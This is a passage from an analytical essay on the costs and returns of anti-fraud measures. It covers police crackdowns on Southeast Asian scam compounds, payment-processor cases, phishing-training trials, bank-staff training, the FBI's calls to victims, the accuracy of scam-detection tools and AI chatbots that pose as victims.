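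The closest match in fraud is the phishing service, which rents fake login pages to other criminals. After a seizure, its customers have to find another supplier, so a 20% to 40% fall in phishing for six weeks is a reasonable first guess. Losses should fall by less if thieves still have more stolen logins than they can use, as Florêncio and Herley argued they did. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 36% between 2023 and 2025, but annual totals can't show whether seizures contributed. A better test would count new fake pages each week, separately for the seized service and its competitors, and compare both counts with banks' losses.

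Warning ads are less likely to work on fraudsters, who know they are breaking the law, than on booter customers, many of whom believed the attacks were legal. The people in fraud who most resemble booter customers are money mules recruited through fake job offers, and a trial could show the ads to people who search for such jobs.

Payment cut-offs apply best to frauds that take card payments, such as fake shops, subscription traps and some tech-support scams. They matter less when victims pay in cryptocurrency, which was involved in more than half of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. Bank transfers to mules are also harder to cut off, since a gang can use many accounts for a short time each. Fraud victims also rarely have anyone like the software company, with the money and the motive to pursue every new account.

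Some fraud is concentrated enough that a single police case can matter. The Star's *Concerted global action against scams sees five masterminds exposed* (2026) describes a group in Phnom Penh, led by two Singaporean brothers and their cousin, whose members allegedly impersonated government officials in 438 cases. Victims lost at least $41m (probably Singapore dollars), an average of about $94,000 per case.

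### Raids on the scam compounds

The Southeast Asian compounds have many workers and relatively few owners. *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* (Scherling, 2026) cites a UN human rights office estimate of 300,000 workers from 66 countries. The best-known alleged owner is Chen Zhi, chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Holding Group. Cambodia extradited him to China in January 2026, after the United States and Britain had imposed sanctions on him.

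Cambodia has carried out the largest recent crackdown. In August 2026 its government announced that in one year it had cleared more than 700 scam sites, arrested nearly 30,000 suspects and deported 58,266 foreigners (Blackburn, 2026, *Cambodia shuts over 700 cyberscam locations over past year, government says*). It also claimed that the country no longer hosted any scam compounds (ABC News, 2026, *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds*).

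Outside evidence is much less favorable. Amnesty International identified 86 compounds in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, according to The Star's *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown* (2026). Amnesty found signs of state action at only 24, and AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) adds that many of those interventions were reactive or ineffective. Amnesty's count predates the last four months of the campaign, so some of the 86 may have closed since. But outsiders can't check, because the government has not published a full list of raided sites, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). In October, The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reported that hardly any of the powerful people the United States had linked to the compounds had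 been arrested.

Plenty of evidence shows that the gangs move. The Cambodian government acknowledges that they now work in small groups from guesthouses, rented homes, vehicles and coffee shops. In Myanmar, the company behind KK Park, a large compound, had already rented another building nearby when the army shut the site in October 2025, a worker there told The New York Times. Asia Sentinel's *US Cyberscam Crackdown May End Cambodian Honeymoon* describes two managers who moved to a Cambodian compound after the authorities seized their previous one, and reports that Prince Group may be shifting some operations to East Timor.

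Cambodia has also emptied its compounds before. An estimated 450,000 Chinese people left the country after it banned online gambling in 2019, but the compounds soon returned, according to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*. The article cites an estimate that they take in $12.5bn to $19bn a year, equivalent to as much as 60% of Cambodia's formal economy. That gives officials a strong reason to tolerate them, although Prime Minister Hun Manet says the industry is "destroying our honest economy", DW reported.

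#### Did fraud fall?

Cambodia's figures cover sites and people, so they don't measure how much fraud the raids prevented. A rough estimate of $350 in takings per worker per day gives an upper limit. If all 58,266 deported foreigners had been scammers and nobody replaced them, the gangs would lose about $7.4bn a year. If the gangs replaced them within three months, the loss would be about $1.8bn. Some of those deported were probably not scammers.

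Complaint data show no fall in fraud so far. China and Myanmar have arrested more than 57,000 Chinese nationals suspected of fraud since July 2023, yet investment fraud losses reported to the FBI rose by 89% between 2023 and 2025. This is a weak test of the arrests' effect, because many of those arrested may have targeted victims in China. Victims of investment scams also tend to report late, so many complaints in 2026 concern payments made before the Cambodian raids. Researchers could see an effect sooner by comparing payments into the raided gangs' cryptocurrency wallets with payments to gangs elsewhere.

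Raids can also justify their cost by freeing trafficked workers. At the earlier estimate of $45,000 of harm per captive per year, freeing half of the 58,266 captives would avoid about $1.3bn of harm a year if the gangs didn't recapture them or traffic others in their place. Raids would have this benefit even if fraud didn't fall, but not if police treated the workers as criminals.

### Seized cryptocurrency and refunds to victims

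The case against Chen Zhi included the seizure of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, according to Loughlin (2025). That sum measures past fraud, so it should not count as fraud prevented. Seizing it still lowers the social cost, even if a government keeps the money and the victims are no better off.

How much fraud a seizure prevents depends on what the gang would have done with the money. Suppose a gang loses $100m and would have spent $10m of it on new compounds, with each dollar spent bringing in $3 from victims. The seizure recovers $100m and prevents up to $30m of fraud. If the gang can borrow the $10m instead, the seizure prevents no fraud.

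Consumer-protection cases can recover money and stop payments. The FTC has sued payment companies that serve scammers for more than two decades, according to its commissioners Ferguson and Meador. In one complaint, the FTC (2020) alleged that the payment company Qualpay processed nearly $80m for MOBE, a fraudulent business-training scheme that took over $300m from consumers. The payments ran from January 2017 until the FTC obtained a court order in June 2018, so Qualpay handled about $4.5m a month on average. An order six months earlier would have prevented up to $27m of losses, or less if MOBE had found another processor.

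Refunds a payment company pays from its own profits are a transfer, like refunds from banks, but the threat of having to pay may make other companies more careful. The FTC's settlement with Paddle, which it accused of giving foreign tech-support schemes access to American card payments, should have that effect. However, the details in The National Law Review don't show whether those schemes took less money after the settlement. The best evidence would be how much money similar schemes using other processors took before and after it.

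### How AI changes the case for policing

AI weakens the case for raids on workers. A former scam compound worker told the Associated Press that with AI he had targeted some 50,000 people in a month, Scherling reports. A gang that needs fewer workers can fit into an apartment, which is harder to find than a compound, and can copy its software to a new address within hours. Arresting an operator now prevents more contacts with potential victims, but only until someone else takes over the program.

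AI does much less to replace the accounts through which gangs collect money. In the earlier invented example, a gang with AI could hold 20,000 conversations but needed only 7,500 to find the 30 payers its mules could handle. A raid that halved its capacity to 10,000 conversations would not reduce its income, but closing half of its mule accounts would cut it from $13,500 to $6,750. With human operators, the same gang collected only 20 payments, so halving its staff would have halved its income.

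As criminals automate, police budgets should therefore shift toward people who recruit money mules, crypto exchanges that launder money, and payment companies that ignore warning signs. These targets are also fewer than the workers, so they fit the first premise better.

### What policing costs and what it must achieve

Anderson and colleagues estimated that the world spent $400m a year on policing cybercrime, about half of it American. That was 1.6% of the roughly $25bn they estimated for defending against shared criminal infrastructure and cleaning up after it.

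The justice system still spends little on each fraud case. In England and Wales, the average fraud against an individual takes £1,008 from the victim and costs police, courts and prisons £136. The 2012 paper cites official figures for 2003–04 in which a typical robbery took £109 but cost the justice system £2,601. Robbery is violent, which justifies some of the difference, and fraudsters abroad are harder to catch.

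Police and other enforcement account for £59 of the £136 per fraud, or about £190m a year across 3.2 million frauds. Doubling that spending would pay for itself if it prevented about 72,000 frauds a year, or 2.3% of the total. This counts every cost in the Home Office average, except banks' prevention work, as a saving. Leaving out the stolen money as well raises the threshold to 3.7%. If spending on courts and prisons doubled too, the thresholds would be 5.2% with the stolen money and 8.5% without it.

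An operation as effective as the FBI's December 2018 seizures would prevent about 6% of a year's fraud if it affected every type of fraud, but no single operation does. If it affected a third of fraud, it would prevent about 2%, so police would need more than one such success a year.

Extra police funding would have to prevent more fraud to beat protection than to break even. On Frontier Economics' figures, the British refund rule prevented 620 to 790 scams for every £1m it cost firms. To match that, an extra £190m for the police would have to prevent 118,000 to 150,000 frauds, or 3.7% to 4.7% of the total. The comparison is rough because the refund rule's effect is uncertain and the average scam it prevented was larger than the average fraud.

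Police could test whether they meet this standard. They usually have more targets than they can pursue, so they could take equally promising ones in random order and compare how much money flowed to gangs they had pursued and to gangs they had not yet pursued. This would measure both the size of the effect and how long it lasts, and it would cost little beyond the record-keeping.

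## Returns to warnings, training and detection tools

Some scams will reach people however many gangs the police break up. Employers train their staff to recognize scams, bank employees question customers before sending a payment, and the FBI calls people while they are being defrauded. Researchers have tested workplace training in large randomized trials. The evidence for the other measures is weaker, though some of them probably save more money.

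### Phishing training at a hospital system

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analyzes eight months of these exercises in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The hospital randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each person one fake email a month. In four groups, people who clicked saw a lesson, which ranged from a page of tips to an interactive quiz about the email. In the control group, they saw only an error page.

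Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which averaged about 14% across the ten emails. Click rates depended far more on the email than on the training. Only 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% did on one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

The effect is small partly because only people who click see a lesson, and many who don't click on one email click on a later one. People who do see a lesson mostly ignore it. More than half of the lessons lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

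Other large studies are no more encouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that lessons given after an employee clicked a phishing link did not help and could make people more likely to click again. Their smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), separated the effect of the lessons' content from the effect of being reminded that phishing exists. According to Ho and colleagues, trained employees did no better than employees who only got an email warning of consequences if they failed again. If that is right, a short reminder could replace most of the lesson.

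### What an avoided click costs

The hospital trial's results allow a rough estimate of the cost per avoided click. Each trained employee received seven fake emails after the first, so avoided about 7 × 1.7% = 0.12 clicks.

| Cost per trained employee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training company's fee | $3.69 |
| Reading eight fake emails, at 30 seconds each and $30 an hour | $2.00 |
| Choosing and setting up the service | $3.50 |
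| Total | $9.19 |

That comes to about $77 per avoided click. The fee is an old price that SecureWorld reported for one company's training. The setup cost comes from *To Do This Properly, You Need More Resources*, a case study of an organization that used at least €50,000 worth of staff time to buy such a service. The table divides that sum among the roughly 15,800 employees in the hospital's training groups, so a smaller employer would pay much more per person.

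Clicking on a simulated phishing email does no harm, so spending $77 per avoided click is worthwhile only if the training also prevents clicks on real phishing emails. Most clicks on real ones do little damage, because the victim still has to type in a password. In exercises at an American university, employees clicked on 12.5% of the simulated emails and submitted their login details in response to 3%. At that ratio, and assuming employees receive as many real phishing emails as simulated ones, avoiding one stolen password costs about $320.

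Sellers of training quote much better returns. A study by the research firm Ponemon, reported by SecureWorld, estimated that phishing cost an average organization of 9,552 people $3.77m a year. Click rates at six organizations fell by 64% after training. Ponemon assumed that three quarters of the improvement would last, and concluded that training saved $189 per employee, about 50 times the fee. But there was no control group, so easier test emails after the training could also explain the fall. Ho and colleagues found that trained employees were 9.5% less likely to click. With that figure, Ponemon's calculation gives a saving of $37 per employee, still four times the cost in the table.

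Even $37 is probably too high, because it is based on the assumption that losses fall in proportion to clicks. Some attacks succeed if just one employee clicks. If an attacker emails five people who each have a 13.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one of them does is 52%. Training that lowers each person's chance to 12.1% reduces this to 48%. With 50 recipients, the chance is over 99.8% with or without the training.

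The same arithmetic is a reason to ask employees to report suspicious emails, since one early report can protect everyone else. At the university, employees reported 5.6% of the fake emails. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 recipients reports an email would be about 94%. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports let a company detect new phishing campaigns quickly without too much work for its security team, and that employees kept reporting for long periods. The value of a report depends on how fast the company deletes the email from other inboxes.

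### How quickly training fades

Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people scored better on security quizzes just after training but returned to their old level four to five months later. In one study the gain disappeared within a month. At the hospital, employees who had recently taken the compulsory yearly security course clicked as often as those who had taken it long before. The course's effect may fade almost immediately, or the course may never have had one.

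Fading matters even more for public education, where nobody can require people to repeat a course. On the central estimate, American adults lose an average of about $300 a year each to fraud, and an hour of their time is worth $14.50 at the rate used earlier. If the effect of a one-hour course lasts five months, the course has to prevent 12% of the average participant's losses over that period to be worth the time. If the effect lasts one month, the course has to prevent 58% of that month's losses. A five-minute lesson whose effect lasts five months would have to prevent only 1%. Trials of public education should therefore compare short lessons with long ones, follow participants for at least half a year, and measure money lost rather than quiz scores.

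### Questions at the bank counter

A woman in Ohio went to her bank to withdraw $15,000 in cash, saying she was buying a boat for her husband. She refused a cashier's check and couldn't describe the boat. The branch manager took her into an office and questioned her for 20 minutes before she explained that a sheriff had called to say she would be arrested for missing jury duty unless she paid a bond through a cryptocurrency machine. The caller was still waiting on her phone in the car, but she kept her money.

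The manager had taken BankSafe, a free online course from AARP, the American organization for people over 50. It teaches bank staff to notice unusual withdrawals, slow the customer down and ask questions. AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training* (2019) reports on a six-month pilot in 11 states, which Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology evaluated. Trained employees stopped an average of $865 each from leaving customers' accounts, compared with $70 each for a control group.

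AARP says that trained staff saved 12 times as much per employee as untrained staff, and elsewhere that they saved 16 times as much. The 16 is the ratio of the groups' total savings, $900,915 and $54,384. The averages imply about 1,040 trained employees and 775 untrained ones, so part of the gap between the totals comes from the trained group being larger. The 12 depends heavily on one customer, who avoided losing $500,000, according to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*. The untrained group's total was far below that, so a trained employee must have handled the case. Without it, trained staff saved about $385 each, 5.5 times as much as untrained staff.

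Trained employees reported more than four times as many suspected incidents, so they may also have recorded more of what they did. A customer whose withdrawal was stopped could have gone to another bank the next day. In 70% of the cases where staff saved money, the suspected thief was a member of the customer's family rather than a stranger running a scam.

Even so, the return is probably high because the cost is low. The course takes AARP trainees about 30 minutes, or $15 of staff time. Excluding the $500,000 case, trained employees saved $315 more than the control group in six months, so the course would pay for itself even if only 5% of that difference were real. This calculation doesn't count the cost of producing the course or the time that staff and honest customers spend on extra questions.

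AARP's more recent claim that BankSafe has saved $400m since 2019 is an estimate rather than a measurement. AARP says it combined self-reported data on customers' accounts with the average savings from the original pilot.

### The FBI's calls to victims of investment fraud

Victims of fake investment schemes often pay many times over several months, so a warning can help even after the first payment. In January 2024 the FBI started Operation Level Up to find these victims while they are still paying. Agents trace payments back from cryptocurrency wallets that receive the proceeds of fraud, with help from crypto exchanges and social media companies, and phone the people who sent them (Ward 2025, *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*). About three quarters of those they reached did not know the investment was fake.

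| Date | People warned | Savings claimed | Savings per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4,300 | $285m | $66,000 |
| June 2025 | 6,475 | $401m | $62,000 |
| FBI report for 2025 | 8,000 | $500m | $63,000 |
| November 2026 | 11,000 | $690m | $63,000 |

The later figures come from the law firm Orrick (2025), HSToday and the Justice Department (2026). The last row's figure is attributed to a newer FBI program, Operation Blackout, but seems to continue the same count.

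None of these announcements includes a method or a comparison group. Reported savings per person barely changed while the number of people warned more than doubled. This could be because the FBI multiplied the number of calls by a fixed amount, or because the average victim had about $63,000 left to lose. The second explanation is plausible, since investment fraud complaints average about $118,000 in losses, so agents would be reaching victims roughly halfway through. Many victims told the FBI that the call stopped them from emptying a retirement account or selling their home. But some would have discovered the fraud soon anyway, when they tried to withdraw money, and others probably kept paying after the call.

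These doubts affect how large the return is more than whether it is positive. If finding and calling each victim costs $2,000, an invented but generous figure, the calls pay for themselves if at least 3% of the claimed savings are real. The FBI could measure the true share without asking victims anything, by calling them in random order and using the blockchain to compare what they paid before and after their turn came.

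Victims have more reason to distrust a phone call than a letter or a message inside a banking app, because criminals also phone victims and claim to be officials who can recover their money. The FBI received more than 10,500 complaints about such recovery scams in 2025, and callers in one scheme pretended to work for its own complaint center, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. FBI agents give victims a way to check who they are and never ask for money, but a victim who has heard a convincing fake official may reasonably hang up on a real one.

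### Accuracy and false alarms

Software that warns people during a call or stops a payment could reach far more people than agents can. Its makers usually report accuracy on test data, which is a poor measure of how useful the software is, because scams make up a large share of the examples in most tests but almost none of real calls and payments.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a phone app catches 95% of scam calls and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 99% of its warnings are correct. If only one call in 1,000 is a scam, then out of 100,000 calls the app catches 95 of the 100 scams but also flags 999 genuine calls, so only 9% of its warnings are correct. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but an app that never gave a warning would be 99.9% accurate.

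share of warnings that are correct = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of calls that are scams, *d* the share of scams the app catches, and *f* the share of genuine calls it flags. Because *p* is tiny, cutting *f* usually helps more than raising *d*. The table below assumes that 2% of scam calls would otherwise lead to a $2,000 payment, that half of people who see a correct warning heed it, and that each false alarm wastes two minutes.

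| Genuine calls flagged | False alarms per 100,000 calls | Correct warnings | Losses avoided | Cost of false alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% | $1,900 | $48 | $1,852 |
| 1% | 999 | 9% | $1,900 | $483 | $1,417 |
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% | $1,900 | $2,414 | −$514 |

People also stop paying attention when most warnings are wrong. In the middle row of the table, if only one person in ten heeded the warnings, the app would prevent $380 of losses but waste $483 worth of people's time.

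Warnings are more likely to be correct when someone asks a chatbot whether a message is a scam, because people ask only when something already seems odd. If half of the messages they ask about are scams, the same error rates make 99% of the chatbot's warnings correct. But suspicious people are the least likely to pay, so the losses avoided per scam detected are probably smaller.

#### From accuracy to losses avoided

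Several steps separate a correct detection from money saved:

share of losses avoided = share of victims who have the tool × share of scams it catches × share who heed the warning × share who don't lose the money some other way

If 20% of likely victims have a tool that catches 95% of scams, half of them heed its warnings, and none of the money saved is lost later, the tool prevents 9.5% of losses. Getting the tool to more people would help much more than raising its detection rate to 99%.

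The scam-detection system that Ma and colleagues built shows how far published tests are from this figure. It reads a conversation between a bank and a customer whose payment looks suspicious, and identifies the type of scam. On 1,115 real conversations, it chose the correct type from six broad categories 84% of the time, and it was much better at identifying specific scams than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model. The test measures how well the system tells scams apart, not how well it separates them from honest payments, so it gives no false-alarm rate. The benefit also depends on timing. In the researchers' sample conversation, the customer has already paid a fake electricity company $500 in gift cards, so the correct diagnosis comes too late to stop the payment.

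### Chatbots that pose as victims

AI can also be used for scambaiting, in which a person or program poses as a potential victim to waste a scammer's time or find out where the money is supposed to go. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyzes a system that used ChatGPT over five months to write emails to 2,638 addresses known to belong to scammers. A person reviewed every message before it went out.

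Scammers replied in 1,285 cases (48.7%), and these conversations averaged 13 messages. About 32% of scammers disclosed useful information, such as a mule's bank account, which the operators passed on to financial institutions. If that rate applies to the scammers who replied, about 410 did so. Reviewing the system's 9,477 messages at a minute each would cost about $4,700, or $12 per disclosure. That is very cheap if banks act on the information, but the researchers did not measure how many accounts were closed or how much loss was avoided.

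*The Imitation Game* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher success rate for a chatbot that contacted sellers of illicit sexual video chats on Telegram, a messaging app. Of the 53 sellers it contacted, 30 (57%) revealed at least one way to pay. Payment details are easier to get from these sellers, who give them to any customer who asks, than from romance scammers, who wait until the victim seems ready.

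Decoys are better used to collect account details than to waste scammers' time, because a wasted conversation costs a gang little when its caller is also a chatbot, while replacing a mule account remains expensive. In the earlier hypothetical example of a gang that uses AI, one more payment is worth about $390 to the gang. Suppose that replacing a mule account costs the gang $100 and that a bank closes the account every time a decoy learns its number. The gang then loses money once about four decoys learn an account number for every real victim who pays. Only 80 of the 20,000 people who replied to the gang would pay, so about 320 decoys would have to learn an account number. If 32% of decoys succeed, that would take roughly 1,000 decoys, or 5% of all replies.

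Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, modeled this contest mathematically, with scammers who look for signs that they are talking to a decoy. They also found that scamming stops being profitable once decoys are common enough. If both sides improved at the same pace, defenders came out ahead, but only under the baseline assumptions. Scammers face false alarms too, because dropping everyone who seems suspicious means losing people who would have paid.

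These results come from simulations. Cryptocurrency could weaken them, since a gang can create a new wallet address for each victim at almost no cost. A disclosed address would still help investigators trace money and help the FBI find other victims to call, but losing it would no longer cost the gang much.

### Which measures AI weakens

AI removes many of the signs of fraud people have learned to look for, such as bad spelling, clumsy translation and a voice that doesn't match. How much this matters for a warning, training program or detection tool depends on how much it relies on those signs.

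| Measure | What it relies on | Likely effect of criminals' AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training to spot suspicious messages | Errors and familiar stories | Weaker, because messages are cleaner and more varied |
| Software that reads the scammer's messages | Wording | Weaker, especially for friendly, patient conversations |
| Bank staff's questions | An unusual payment and a story that doesn't hold up | Little change, though criminals can coach victims better |
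| Calls to victims | Traced payments | No change in finding victims, but calls are easier to fake |
| Chatbots that pose as victims | Scammers' failure to recognize them | Wasted time costs gangs less, while lost accounts cost as much as before |

Training is the defense most vulnerable to AI. At the hospital, the vacation-policy phishing email drew about 17 percentage points more clicks than an average one, ten times the reduction from training. AI makes it easy for fraudsters to write many versions of an email and keep the one that works best.

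Lessons from one email may also not carry over to the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 exercises with 19,341 employees at the American university mentioned above. Many employees fell for the same trick again straight after a lesson about it. Those who clicked and saw the lesson were between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next fake email than they would otherwise have been, and the effect was stronger when the two emails used similar cues.

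Lesson pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased repeat clicking, while pages that explained how to report a suspicious message, or how scammers exploit emotions, could largely eliminate it. Employees did not choose which page they saw, but each page was paired with a particular email, so the emails could explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that training will hold up better against AI if it teaches people what to do when a message asks for money or a password, instead of how to spot a fake.
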